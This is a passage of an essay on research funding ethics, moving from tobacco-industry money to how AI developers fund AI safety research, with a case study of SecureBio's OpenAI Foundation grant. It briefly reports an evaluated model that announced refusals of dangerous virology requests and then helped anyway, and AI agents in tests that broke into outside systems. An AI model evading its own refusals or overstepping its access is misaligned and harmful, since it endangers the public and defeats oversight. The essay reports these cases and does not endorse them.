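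Many health organisations refused to wait for such evidence. The World Health Organization said in 2017 that it would not work with the Foundation and that governments shouldn't either. The Bangladeshi charity BRAC returned its grant, and after pressure from its health sciences staff, the University of Cape Town said it would take no more of the Foundation's money. When 123 health groups urged Philip Morris International to stop making cigarettes if it was serious, the company gave the same no-difference argument as in the chemist's case, saying that smokers would only switch to its competitors' brands.

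In 2023 the company ended the agreement with a last payment of $122.5 million. By then it had paid $407 million of the promised $960 million. The Foundation appointed a new president from the anti-smoking movement and in May 2024 renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024), a follow-up to the 2009 paper, tried to apply the eight criteria to the new arrangement. It concluded that a thorough assessment was impossible because the Foundation had not announced critical details of how it would govern itself and make decisions.

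The Foundation is now more independent in one respect, since the company can no longer threaten to withhold a payment. TobaccoTactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports that it relies mostly on investments bought with the company's money. Its total assets were worth $115.4 million at the end of 2025, about $14 million less than a year before. At that rate they would last roughly another eight years. The Foundation says it does not accept money from tobacco companies, but its bylaws allow it to, so it may reconsider whether to do so when its money runs low. The World Health Organization repeated its refusal in June 2024.

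### Public contracts and arm's-length funding

Most companies that pay for research have a better record than Philip Morris, and most universities want rules that let them work with some of those companies. ALLEA wrote its statement for such cases, mainly lasting collaborations such as a sponsored chair or doctoral project. ALLEA does not think any formula can settle these cases, but it recommends several safeguards.

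One condition is a public contract that defines the ethical standards, what counts as breaking them, and how the university can withdraw. ALLEA mentions sponsors who want to approve results before publication, or who don't want study participants to know who is paying for the study. A dean might accept such a clause in a private contract but would be embarrassed to publish it. Publishing the contract doesn't address unwritten pressures, though, such as the hope of renewal.

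ALLEA also suggests limiting any one company's influence by making the collaboration shorter or narrower, or by adding a public funder. To judge that influence, universities need to look at all their agreements together. If an oil company already pays for one of a department's ten professors, a second and third sponsored post might each look harmless, but by the fourth the company is paying for 40% of the professors, and the other six may hesitate to criticise it. ALLEA therefore wants institutions to monitor their overall dependence and publish the results, for instance in an annual report.

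Regular reviews let the university check whether the company is keeping to the terms and decide whether to continue. They achieve little if the university can't afford to end the agreement, so they work best when the university also limits how much it depends on the company's money. ALLEA also proposes that researchers who want a collaboration write a self-assessment, which an independent committee then judges. This addresses a weakness of PERIL, where the people rating the risk may also be the ones who want the money.

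The most substantial safeguard is arm's-length funding, in which the money passes through an independent body that chooses who receives it. ALLEA gives the example of Vista, a Norwegian research programme. Equinor, the state-owned oil and gas company, funds it, currently with €10 million over seven years. The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters invites applications, reviews them and selects the projects. Equinor has two representatives on the programme's board, and the academy chooses the chair and the other members.

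Equinor still chooses the research topics, so Vista protects much better against a biased choice of researchers than against a biased choice of topics. The academy selects the researchers, which means the company can't pick those whose methods suit it, as the drug companies did with heart drugs. But if Equinor asked for research on storing carbon dioxide under the seabed, the academy could only choose the best proposals on that subject. An economist who wanted to study how fast Norway should stop drilling would have nothing to apply for.

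Vista does well on the 2009 criteria for competition but poorly on those for the independence of its agenda. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had a similar weakness, since its agreement with the company fixed the general subject in advance. The Health Effects Institute shows that a sponsor can also give up control of the agenda. Equinor could let the academy choose topics anywhere in energy research after hearing the company's suggestions. It might then pay less, because the work would have less practical value to it. The size of the reduction would be a fair measure of how far it had been paying for science in general.

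### Bans by journals and universities

Some institutions have decided not to accept tobacco money under any conditions. In 1982, the University of Sydney adopted a policy of refusing the industry's support, and about twenty years later the Harvard School of Public Health prohibited its staff from taking it.

Journals addressed the question later. In *Changing Tobacco Control's policy on tobacco industry-funded research*, Malone (2013) announced that the leading journal in the field would no longer follow the usual practice of welcoming good science from any source as long as the authors disclose who paid. In 2018 the International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health went further and stopped publishing work with any tobacco or e-cigarette industry funding, as well as considering papers by authors who take such money for their research costs or salary.

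A journal can enforce a ban only if it knows where the money came from. Adams and Gregan cite a 2023 study in which two-thirds of researchers with direct or indirect tobacco funding had declared it incompletely or not at all. They also ask what an editor should do when an author well known for past industry funding declares no interests. The environmental health journal nearly published a special issue organised by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and withdrew it in 2019 only after its managing editor learned about the tobacco connection.

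Bans can also push research into outlets with weaker checks. Legg and colleagues complain that the Foundation and its grantees often published reports on their own websites or posted papers online without prior peer review. Researchers whom the best journals won't consider have few other options, though this may have been a deliberate strategy. A reader who wants to know whether heated tobacco is safer than cigarettes might be better off if a strict journal had reviewed the company's study and printed a prominent warning about who paid.

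Dutch universities have applied a conditional ban to fossil fuel companies. In 2023 the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam decided not to start new research projects with fossil fuel companies unless they could show a commitment to the Paris climate agreement. By early 2025 Wageningen University had a formal framework and procedure for assessing research projects with fossil fuel partners. ALLEA suggests similarly requiring companies to commit to the agreement, and also to stop lobbying against it.

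Such a condition gives an oil company a reason to change, which a permanent ban does not. The university must also judge whether the company is sincere, and ALLEA recommends relying on outside assessors for this. The approach would not work for cigarette companies, because they would have to stop selling cigarettes to stop doing harm. An oil company can at least try to become a wind power company, and Equinor has moved partly in that direction.

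### The University of California's review

In 2007 the University of California came close to restricting tobacco money but chose a special review instead. At the time, its researchers held 23 tobacco-funded grants worth $16 million, according to California Healthline's *UC Regents Reject Ban on Tobacco-Funded Research*. That September the Regents, who govern the university, voted 14 to 4 to keep accepting the money. Corporations and Health Watch's *Corporations and Campus Research* (2008) notes that nearly all the Regents expressed disdain for the industry, but several deferred to professors' concerns about academic freedom.

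The University of California Regents' *Regent Policy 2309* (2007) sets out the procedure for seeking research money from a tobacco company. Before anyone applies, at least three professors with relevant expertise must review the proposal and write a report. The chancellor, who heads the campus, then approves or rejects the proposal in writing, and the university posts the report and the decision online. The policy also urges researchers to consider whether another funder would serve their work better, which is a very mild form of the exhaustion test.

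The reviewers judge only whether the methods are sound and likely to lead to objective conclusions. The study of scarred lungs would probably pass easily, because the usual objection to it is about what the company gains from the announcement. A check on methods may also miss some bias, since in drug research the standard checks did not explain why sponsored trials favour the sponsor.

Even so, campuses stopped applying to tobacco companies. University of California (2011) told the Regents that no campus had reported a new proposal or award up to the middle of that year. Only two older projects remained, one on breast cancer and one on helping teenagers stop smoking, with a combined $2.9 million from Philip Morris. UCSF (2013), the university's San Francisco campus, reported that both had been due to end by July 2013 without renewal and that there were still no new applications. The Regents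 stopped asking for the annual report in 2014.

So the result was roughly what a ban would have produced, although the board had voted against one. The review may have caused this, because few researchers would want a committee report and a chancellor's letter about their tobacco application published online. But the companies may also have been offering less money, or professors may have lost interest for other reasons. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with similar universities that had no review.

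The policy was still in force in August 2026. The University of California's *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry* now warns campuses that tobacco money can come through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and the university keeps a list of them. The university also runs a research programme funded largely by a state surcharge on cigarettes, so Californian scientists can still do research with money from smokers. Cohen and colleagues rated this funding model among the most acceptable.

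### Does a ban violate academic freedom?

The professors' objection had been official policy since 2005, when their representative assembly resolved that each of them should be free to take or refuse money from any source. University of California's *Tobacco* quotes the resolution, under which no department or other unit may refuse a grant because of its source unless the Regents direct it to. The UCSD Guardian's *Regents Drop Ban on Tobacco Research* (2007) reports that opponents of the ban thought restricting academic freedom would be more dangerous than the money.

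The worry is partly justified. If a majority of a department can stop a colleague from taking tobacco money, it can presumably do the same with money from oil, weapons or an unpopular foundation. Professors could then block research they dislike by objecting to whoever pays for it. An honest scientist would also lose a grant because of what the funding company did, perhaps decades ago.

One reply is that academic freedom covers what researchers study and publish, but does not entitle them to every source of money. The lung researcher may study scars whether or not the institute accepts the company's money. This reply is convincing when other funders are available. If no one else will fund the study, a ban on the company's money stops it as surely as a ban on the subject would.

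A stronger reply is that sponsors can restrict academic freedom too. A company whose approval is required before a paper is published has more control over it than any faculty vote does. Taking the money can also affect colleagues' freedom. ALLEA says that when a whole research group depends on a sponsor, other members may feel pressure not to do critical work. Colleagues can also lose their own grants, as they did under the Australian cancer councils' rule.

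These replies justify conditions on grants more easily than they justify bans, because a contract can guarantee the right to publish without excluding anyone. A ban needs a further reason that applies to one industry and not to every unpopular one. For tobacco, that reason is a 2006 ruling in which an American federal judge found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed scientific documents, and that their fraud was continuing. A university could refuse money from any company that a court has found to have corrupted science in this way. The rule would cover the big American cigarette makers but not most brewers and oil companies, and a department could not extend it simply by voting.

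### What fundraisers and the public accept

Few institutions have worked out their rules in this much detail. In Rahwan and Leuker's survey, only a minority of fundraisers worked somewhere with a policy on tainted donors, and only four of the 18 policies ruled out donations from criminals.

Rahwan and Leuker's main experiments tested what such a policy might include. Two samples of the American public (2,019 and 2,566 people) and the 694 professional fundraisers read about an invented donation and said whether an institution should accept it. The researchers varied what the donor had done and whether the gift was anonymous. For the second public sample and the fundraisers, they also varied whether the gift was $100 or $100,000. Members of the public read about a gift to a university, a museum or a charity, while the fundraisers considered a gift to their own employer.

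| Donor | Public who would accept | Fundraisers who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of sexual assault, money from elsewhere | 36% | Not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from elsewhere | 52% | Not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from the fraud | 18% | Not asked |
| Convicted of hiding a product's health risks, money from that crime | 22% | Not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, source of money not stated | 52% | 37% |
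| Head of a company that some people admire and others criticise | 84% | 80% |

The fundraisers were more cautious than the public, and they were warier of large gifts than of small ones. Across the tainted donors, 67% of fundraisers would accept $100 but only 50% would accept $100,000, and 25% would accept $100,000 from a criminal. If they had only been weighing the good the money could do against the taint, the larger gift should have been more acceptable. Rahwan and Leuker suggest that fundraisers may understand the long-term damage to reputation better than the public does. Another possible reason, drawn from PERIL, is that an institution comes to rely more on a large gift than on a small one.

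Anonymity made tainted gifts only slightly more acceptable, and among fundraisers even this effect was uncertain. So Lessig's view that anonymity is what makes a criminal's gift tolerable had little support. Both groups tended to believe that an institution could keep such a gift secret, which seems optimistic given that Jeffrey Epstein's anonymous gifts to MIT became public.

None of the invented donors was a company, but two of them resemble a tobacco company. More than four-fifths of the public would accept money from the heads of the admired and criticised companies, and someone who sees a tobacco company as a lawful business with critics might group it with those. Someone who remembers the court's findings might instead compare it to the donor who hid a product's health risks, whom nearly four-fifths would refuse. A university that asked people whether it should take "tobacco money"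 could therefore get either answer, depending on how much of the history it included in the question.

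## How much of the money for AI safety research comes from AI developers?

The lung researcher at least knows that the $600,000 comes from a cigarette company. An AI safety researcher may be applying to a charity whose endowment is OpenAI stock, to a government fund that Anthropic helped to pay for, or to a philanthropist who bought shares in a developer years ago. Most of the grant money that can be traced has a link of this kind, though only a small part comes straight from a company. (Developers also employ safety researchers of their own, which probably costs them far more than their grants to outsiders.)

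The table starts with the funders closest to the developers.

| Kind of funder | Example | Recent sum | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not announced | OpenAI |
| A foundation that owns a developer's stock | OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million for "AI resilience" | A programme led by an OpenAI co-founder |
| Developers' staff and early investors | Coefficient Giving | $36 million to one research group | Coefficient |
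| A pooled fund run by the industry | AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million in December 2025 | The companies' joint forum |
| A pooled fund run by a government | Alignment Project | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute |
| A government | UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | UK AI Security Institute |
| A foundation with no stake | Packard Foundation | Part of the AI Safety Fund | The companies' joint forum |

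The Packard Foundation has no stake in an AI developer, but the companies' forum now distributes the foundation's contribution. A researcher judging a grant's independence therefore has to find out both who provided the money and who awards it.

### Grants straight from a company

The direct grants with published sums are fairly small. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to a research network that studies how AI affects children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. The publication commitment is valuable because much of the sponsorship effect in the drug trials Oostrom studied seemed to come from unpublished results.

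The OpenAI Safety Fellowship involves a closer relationship. OpenAI chooses outside researchers, pays them a monthly stipend for five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, and expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI's staff also mentor the fellows, who get credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems.

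### The OpenAI Foundation

Far more money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States. It began that year with about $14 million.

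Almost all of this wealth depends on the price of one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the valuation it is seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. That change lowers the value of a 26% stake, which the foundation held in October 2025, by $39 billion. OpenAI's chair explained in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the foundation also gains extra shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Research showing that OpenAI's models were too dangerous to sell could therefore cost the foundation far more than it will ever spend on safety.

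The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to safety research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million appears to have gone to 208 community organisations, leaving almost nothing for safety research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, adds that the foundation has approved $1 billion in grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million.

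Much of that billion isn't for safety either. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 non-profits, including a jazz workshop in Nashville. The foundation has also promised $100 million for disease research, on top of its $250 million for jobs. The safety money comes from its AI resilience programme, which by early June 2026 was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides this work into engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, but doesn't say how much each area will get.

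Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the programme, co-founded OpenAI, and Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the two organisations as closely tied and reports that more than 60 groups have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that wants the charity's assets to serve the public. Zaremba wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate models, but the article doesn't mention a rule for grants that concern OpenAI. A non-profit that wanted to test OpenAI's models could therefore have to ask one of OpenAI's founders for the money.

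### Coefficient Giving and private donors

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, was funding AI safety research long before most other current funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it gave away more than $1 billion in 2025 and expects to give about $2 billion in 2026. Much of this goes to global health and farm animal welfare. But in November 2025 it gave $36 million to a single AI safety group, Redwood Research, about as much as the UK's Alignment Project awarded to 60 projects in its first round.

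Coefficient has several publicly known ties to AI developers. Facebook's parent company, Meta, builds AI models. Moskovitz was among the first investors in Anthropic, in 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that its director at the time, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of an OpenAI researcher. Karnofsky has since married Amodei, who is now Anthropic's president, and gone to work for the company. An encyclopedia article, *Coefficient Giving*, lists him as one of Coefficient's five board members.

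In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient doesn't have the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of most of its staff, but it is hard to accept for the whole board. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the combined stake of Anthropic's seven founders at roughly $150 billion. If they hold equal shares, Amodei's is worth about $21 billion.

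Other donors also give through Coefficient. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total, or up to a fifth. Some of them may have made their money in AI, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors' earlier gifts went mostly to global health.

Employees of AI developers can also give to researchers directly. These donors may soon be the largest group, but they are the hardest to count because nobody publishes a total, and private donors don't have to explain their choices or follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

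### The $40 billion forecast

In September 2026 Berger said that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, the equivalent of four or five Gates Foundations. The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected $370 billion in new charitable assets if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion.

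Only Anthropic has listed so far. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and that the offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. BusinessToday's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* reports that in September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out listing in 2026, saying the company had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments.

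Most of Anthropic's new wealth isn't available to give yet. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders and other large holders up to a year, though other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be $120 billion at the offer price. At Ransohoff's rate of spending, they would give $12 billion a year, but a fall in the share price would reduce that too.

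Even 1% of $40 billion would give safety research $400 million a year, three times what the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June for its whole resilience programme. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If evaluators come to depend on gifts of Anthropic and OpenAI stock, their budgets will rise and fall with investors' confidence in the companies they evaluate. A serious accident could then cut the money for safety research just when more people wanted it done.

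### Funds that pool company money

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic partners. The four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls it the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund itself since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

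The AI Safety Fund started at arm's length from the AI companies and is now much closer to them, although its donors haven't changed. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants from the fund, worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The recipients listed in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include several universities, as well as Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, three organizations that evaluate AI models. The announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or give a rule on conflicts of interest. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

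AI companies are less directly involved in the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing the project's total funding to more than £27 million. Other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*).

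The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. OpenAI says in BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that its money doesn't influence the selection and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's $7.5 million would pay for about 12 of the 60.

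This is a better arrangement than Norway's Vista programme, where the oil company chooses the topics, but it still leaves some connections to AI developers. Granted AI lists Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, among the project's advisers, though advisers don't necessarily choose grants. The institute also needs developers' cooperation to test their models before release, so it has its own reason to stay on good terms with them.

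A recent example from mathematics shows that giving money through an intermediary doesn't resolve objections to the funder's own conduct. In October 2026, after a backlash from mathematicians over its work in their field, OpenAI pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics. Mathematicians who receive some of this money will get it from a foundation they already know, not directly from OpenAI. But Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That seems to be a complaint about what OpenAI is doing to mathematics. People who share it have little reason to be reassured by the Simons Foundation's role, and may suspect that OpenAI is buying goodwill.

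### Governments and foundations with no stake

Governments can fund safety research without help from companies, but the sums are modest. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for work on protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets from AI-related risks. Berger thinks governments' own safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropy has to build expertise until governments are ready to regulate.

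Foundations with no stake in AI developers are harder to find than one might expect. Two of the AI Safety Fund's four philanthropic partners seem to qualify: the Packard Foundation, whose fortune came from Hewlett-Packard, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, whose founder published computer magazines. The other two, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, do not. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google and invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led.

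If even a tiny shareholding counts as a stake, there may soon be nobody with "no stake". Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 share index within weeks of its listing, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. Many charities' endowments and many researchers' pensions would own a little of the company. It makes more sense to count a holding as a link only if it is large enough for the funder to notice when the share price falls.

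### What only a developer can provide

Credits for using a public model are equivalent to cash, because another funder could buy them. No other funder could buy access to an unreleased model, a company's training data or the records of what its AI agents did. Researchers can study the inner workings of open-weight models, which anyone may download, but they can't learn from this whether a particular company's next model is safe. OpenAI says developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and huge amounts of computing power.

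Developers therefore decide who can evaluate their unreleased models, and they often pay for the evaluation too. Typically, the company hires an outside group, gives it early access for a limited time, and agrees with it on what it may publish. Accountants are similarly paid by the firms they audit. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose both the fee and the access, and another client could replace only the fee. METR, a non-profit evaluator, accepts free access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations, so it has no fee to lose but still depends on developers for access.

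Philanthropy can also cover the fee. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the break-in. Because Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient for funding, it could criticise OpenAI much more freely than a group that needed OpenAI's next contract. But Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Nothing suggests that these ties affected Redwood's work. Still, a rival's money can also bias a study, as it did in the drug trials Oostrom studied. In AI safety, funders who are independent of one developer often have links to another.

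### How much money has no link?

Nobody publishes a full account of who pays for safety research, but grants of known size allow a rough estimate. The "at least" and "at most" figures in this table depend on how much of the Alignment Project's money came from companies other than OpenAI, and on whether Coefficient's ties count as a link.

| Grants | Total | No link, at least | No link, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
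| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | $130 million | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient Giving, to Redwood | $36 million | 0 | $36 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million | Little | $29 million |
| AI Safety Fund, latest round | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| OpenAI, research on children | $2 million | 0 | 0 |
| All of these | $214 million | About $5 million | $70 million |

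That gives a range of 2% to 33%. Both ends are unlikely. Several governments back the Alignment Project, so companies can't have supplied all of its money, and three other companies contributed, so OpenAI can't have been the only corporate donor. If companies supplied half of the project's money, and Coefficient counts as linked to a developer, about $23 million of the $214 million has no such link, or 11%. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants may go mostly to pandemics, cybersecurity and young people. If only a quarter of that money is for model safety, the total falls to about $117 million and the share with no link rises to 20%.

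On the same assumptions, companies themselves supplied about $25 million, which is 12% of the larger total and 21% of the smaller one. Most of the rest came from the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient.

If Coefficient counts as independent, the share of money with no link to AI developers rises to between 28% and 50%. This classification would matter even more if the estimate included Coefficient's many AI safety grants besides the one to Redwood. The independent share would be higher if the estimate also counted other governments' research budgets, and lower if it counted private gifts from developers' staff. A reasonable guess is that 10% to 20% of the money has no link at all, and that share could shrink quickly once Anthropic's shareholders are free to sell their shares.

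## Should safety researchers accept money from AI developers?

Safety researchers who refuse money from every funder linked to an AI developer have few other places to apply, but accepting it may make it harder for them to criticise the companies that most need criticism. SecureBio faced this choice in 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation offered it a large grant. The case is especially useful because SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models, and because one of its staff publicly explained what might go wrong.

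### SecureBio's $17.2 million

SecureBio is a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Its Detection division looks for dangerous viruses in wastewater and nasal swabs. Ordinary monitoring looks for known threats, so it could miss a new, engineered virus. Detection instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample without needing a target chosen in advance.

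The system's main weakness is speed. It takes 14 days to get from a sample to a usable result, and a contagious virus can spread a long way in that time. According to SecureBio's announcement, the $17.2 million grant pays for a year's work to cut this to three days. Most of the gain should come from practical changes, such as moving samples to the laboratory faster and preparing them by machine. The grant will also pay to extend nasal swabbing to three more cities and for people to look for ways to evade the system. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but had been running well below that because the materials were too expensive.

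SecureBio's AI team tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its leaders, budget and goals are separate from Detection's. The grant can be spent only on Detection, and it puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say. Under the AI team's published rules, SecureBio never accepts payment that depends on an evaluation's results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

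### The GPT-5.5 report

This separation was tested when OpenAI gave SecureBio's AI team two unreleased versions of its GPT-5.5 model to evaluate from 2 to 9 April 2026. The team's leaders knew at the time that SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months and that the signs were good, but that the foundation hadn't yet decided.

SecureBio published its report while the grant was still pending, and parts of it are unflattering to OpenAI. On a test of practical virology, the newer version outscored every human expert who had taken it. It also sometimes refused a dangerous request and then helped anyway. In one task it announced a refusal in every run, but in many of those runs it went on to research an "alternative" plan that met much of the original request. (The versions that SecureBio tested lacked OpenAI's separate filter for biological content, so this finding concerns the model's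 own refusals and not all the protections in the released product.)

This is good evidence that the pending grant did not lead the AI team to suppress a finding, but weaker evidence that it did not affect the report's tone. The report's summary calls the refusals "relatively robust" and doesn't mention that some of them contained part of the answer. SecureBio's staff member later described the safeguards on those tests much more harshly, as illusory. In the Cochrane review of drug trials, sponsored researchers were less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results, so a summary is a likely place for bias to appear.

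There are innocent explanations too. Three experts spent about 22 hours talking to the models and found that the models usually steered dangerous questions towards safer answers. SecureBio also acknowledged in the summary that it didn't know whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. A fairer check would compare SecureBio's summaries for OpenAI's models with its summaries for rival models, before and after the grant.

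### What could still go wrong

A SecureBio staff member worried that the AI team might soften its criticism of OpenAI so that the foundation would give Detection more money later. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and their boards are almost identical. The staff member pointed to the GPT-5.5 report and the AI team's policies, and promised to speak out, and resign if necessary, if anyone used the grant to pressure the evaluators.

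That is a convincing answer to open pressure. It does less to address what the staff member considered the real danger, a gradual drift towards generosity that nobody asks for, because people don't resign over slightly kinder wording. But the AI team has a closer financial tie to OpenAI than the grant. OpenAI paid the costs of the GPT-5.5 evaluation, and no division separated that money from the people writing the report, so anyone who would refuse the grant to protect the evaluations should object to that payment first.

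Another worry was that better defences might encourage developers to relax their own safeguards. This seems possible, but the effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefit. Suppose that faster detection cuts the expected harm from an outbreak by 20%. Outbreaks would then have to become 25% more likely to cancel the gain, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If OpenAI's models accounted for a quarter of the total risk, the risk from those models would have to double to raise the total by that much. These figures are invented, and other developers might relax their safeguards as well. But a pilot programme in a few cities is unlikely to make any company relax its safeguards that much, and the system would also catch outbreaks that had nothing to do with AI.

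The staff member worried most that OpenAI might use the grant as political cover, pointing to it when critics or legislators asked what the company was doing about the danger. The answer was that nobody should accept this excuse, and that people should keep pressing OpenAI to slow down and governments to regulate. This is more a request to the public than a safeguard, because SecureBio can't control what OpenAI says about the grant or whether politicians believe it.

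SecureBio can control what it says itself, though, and its announcement does not read like an advertisement. In it, SecureBio names OpenAI among three developers whose models had recently broken into other companies' systems during tests, and says the world needs defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards. Frederick Douglass complained that the Free Church's ministers took the slaveholders' money and fell silent about slavery, but SecureBio has not fallen silent so far. Refusing the money would also have denied OpenAI only a little protection from criticism, since its foundation could have announced a grant to another good cause the same week.

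The case for accepting this grant is therefore strong. The work could save many lives, OpenAI has no obvious interest in whether a sequencer finds a virus in Chicago's sewage, and the recipients have kept criticising OpenAI. The case would be much weaker if the money had gone to the AI team.

### Lending credibility

Some critics think safety researchers should stay away from AI developers altogether. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) gives four reasons for not doing such research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reasons concern jobs, but some would also count against accepting grants.

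| Ellen's reason | Does it apply to a job at a developer? | Does it apply to a developer's grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods can't keep up with the growing complexity of AI systems | Yes | Yes, and to anyone else's grant |
| The results help companies build and sell more capable models | Yes | Yes, if the researcher publishes them, whoever pays |
| Competition changes what companies ask of staff, and long hours among well-paid colleagues distort judgement | Yes | Only slightly |
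| Looking serious about safety helps companies to recruit, lobby and advertise | Yes | Yes, though usually less |

The top two reasons are objections to the research itself, so if Ellen is right about them, a researcher with a government grant should also work on something else. The bottom two concern the tie to the company.

An outside evaluator's involvement can make a developer look more trustworthy, and this concern is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the document in which the company reports on the model's safety, has a section on SecureBio's evaluation. Readers who see an outside expert's name there may trust the rest of the document more, but that would be true even if SecureBio had worked for free. Refusing the money doesn't stop a developer from benefiting from an evaluator's reputation, and refusing to evaluate leaves the public with only the developer's word.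 An evaluator can limit the problem by publishing its own report, as SecureBio does, so that the company can't choose which findings people see.

Researchers can also lend credibility in less visible ways. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation for people who want to do good, lists vacancies at AI developers. A staff member replied to Ellen's post that a job at a developer, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. Another reader then asked whether the listings were improving the developers' reputations. 80,000 Hours advises people in an article to take enormous care before working for an organisation that might be a huge force for harm, but Ellen doubted that many applicants read it before clicking on the advertisements.

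### A grant is not a job

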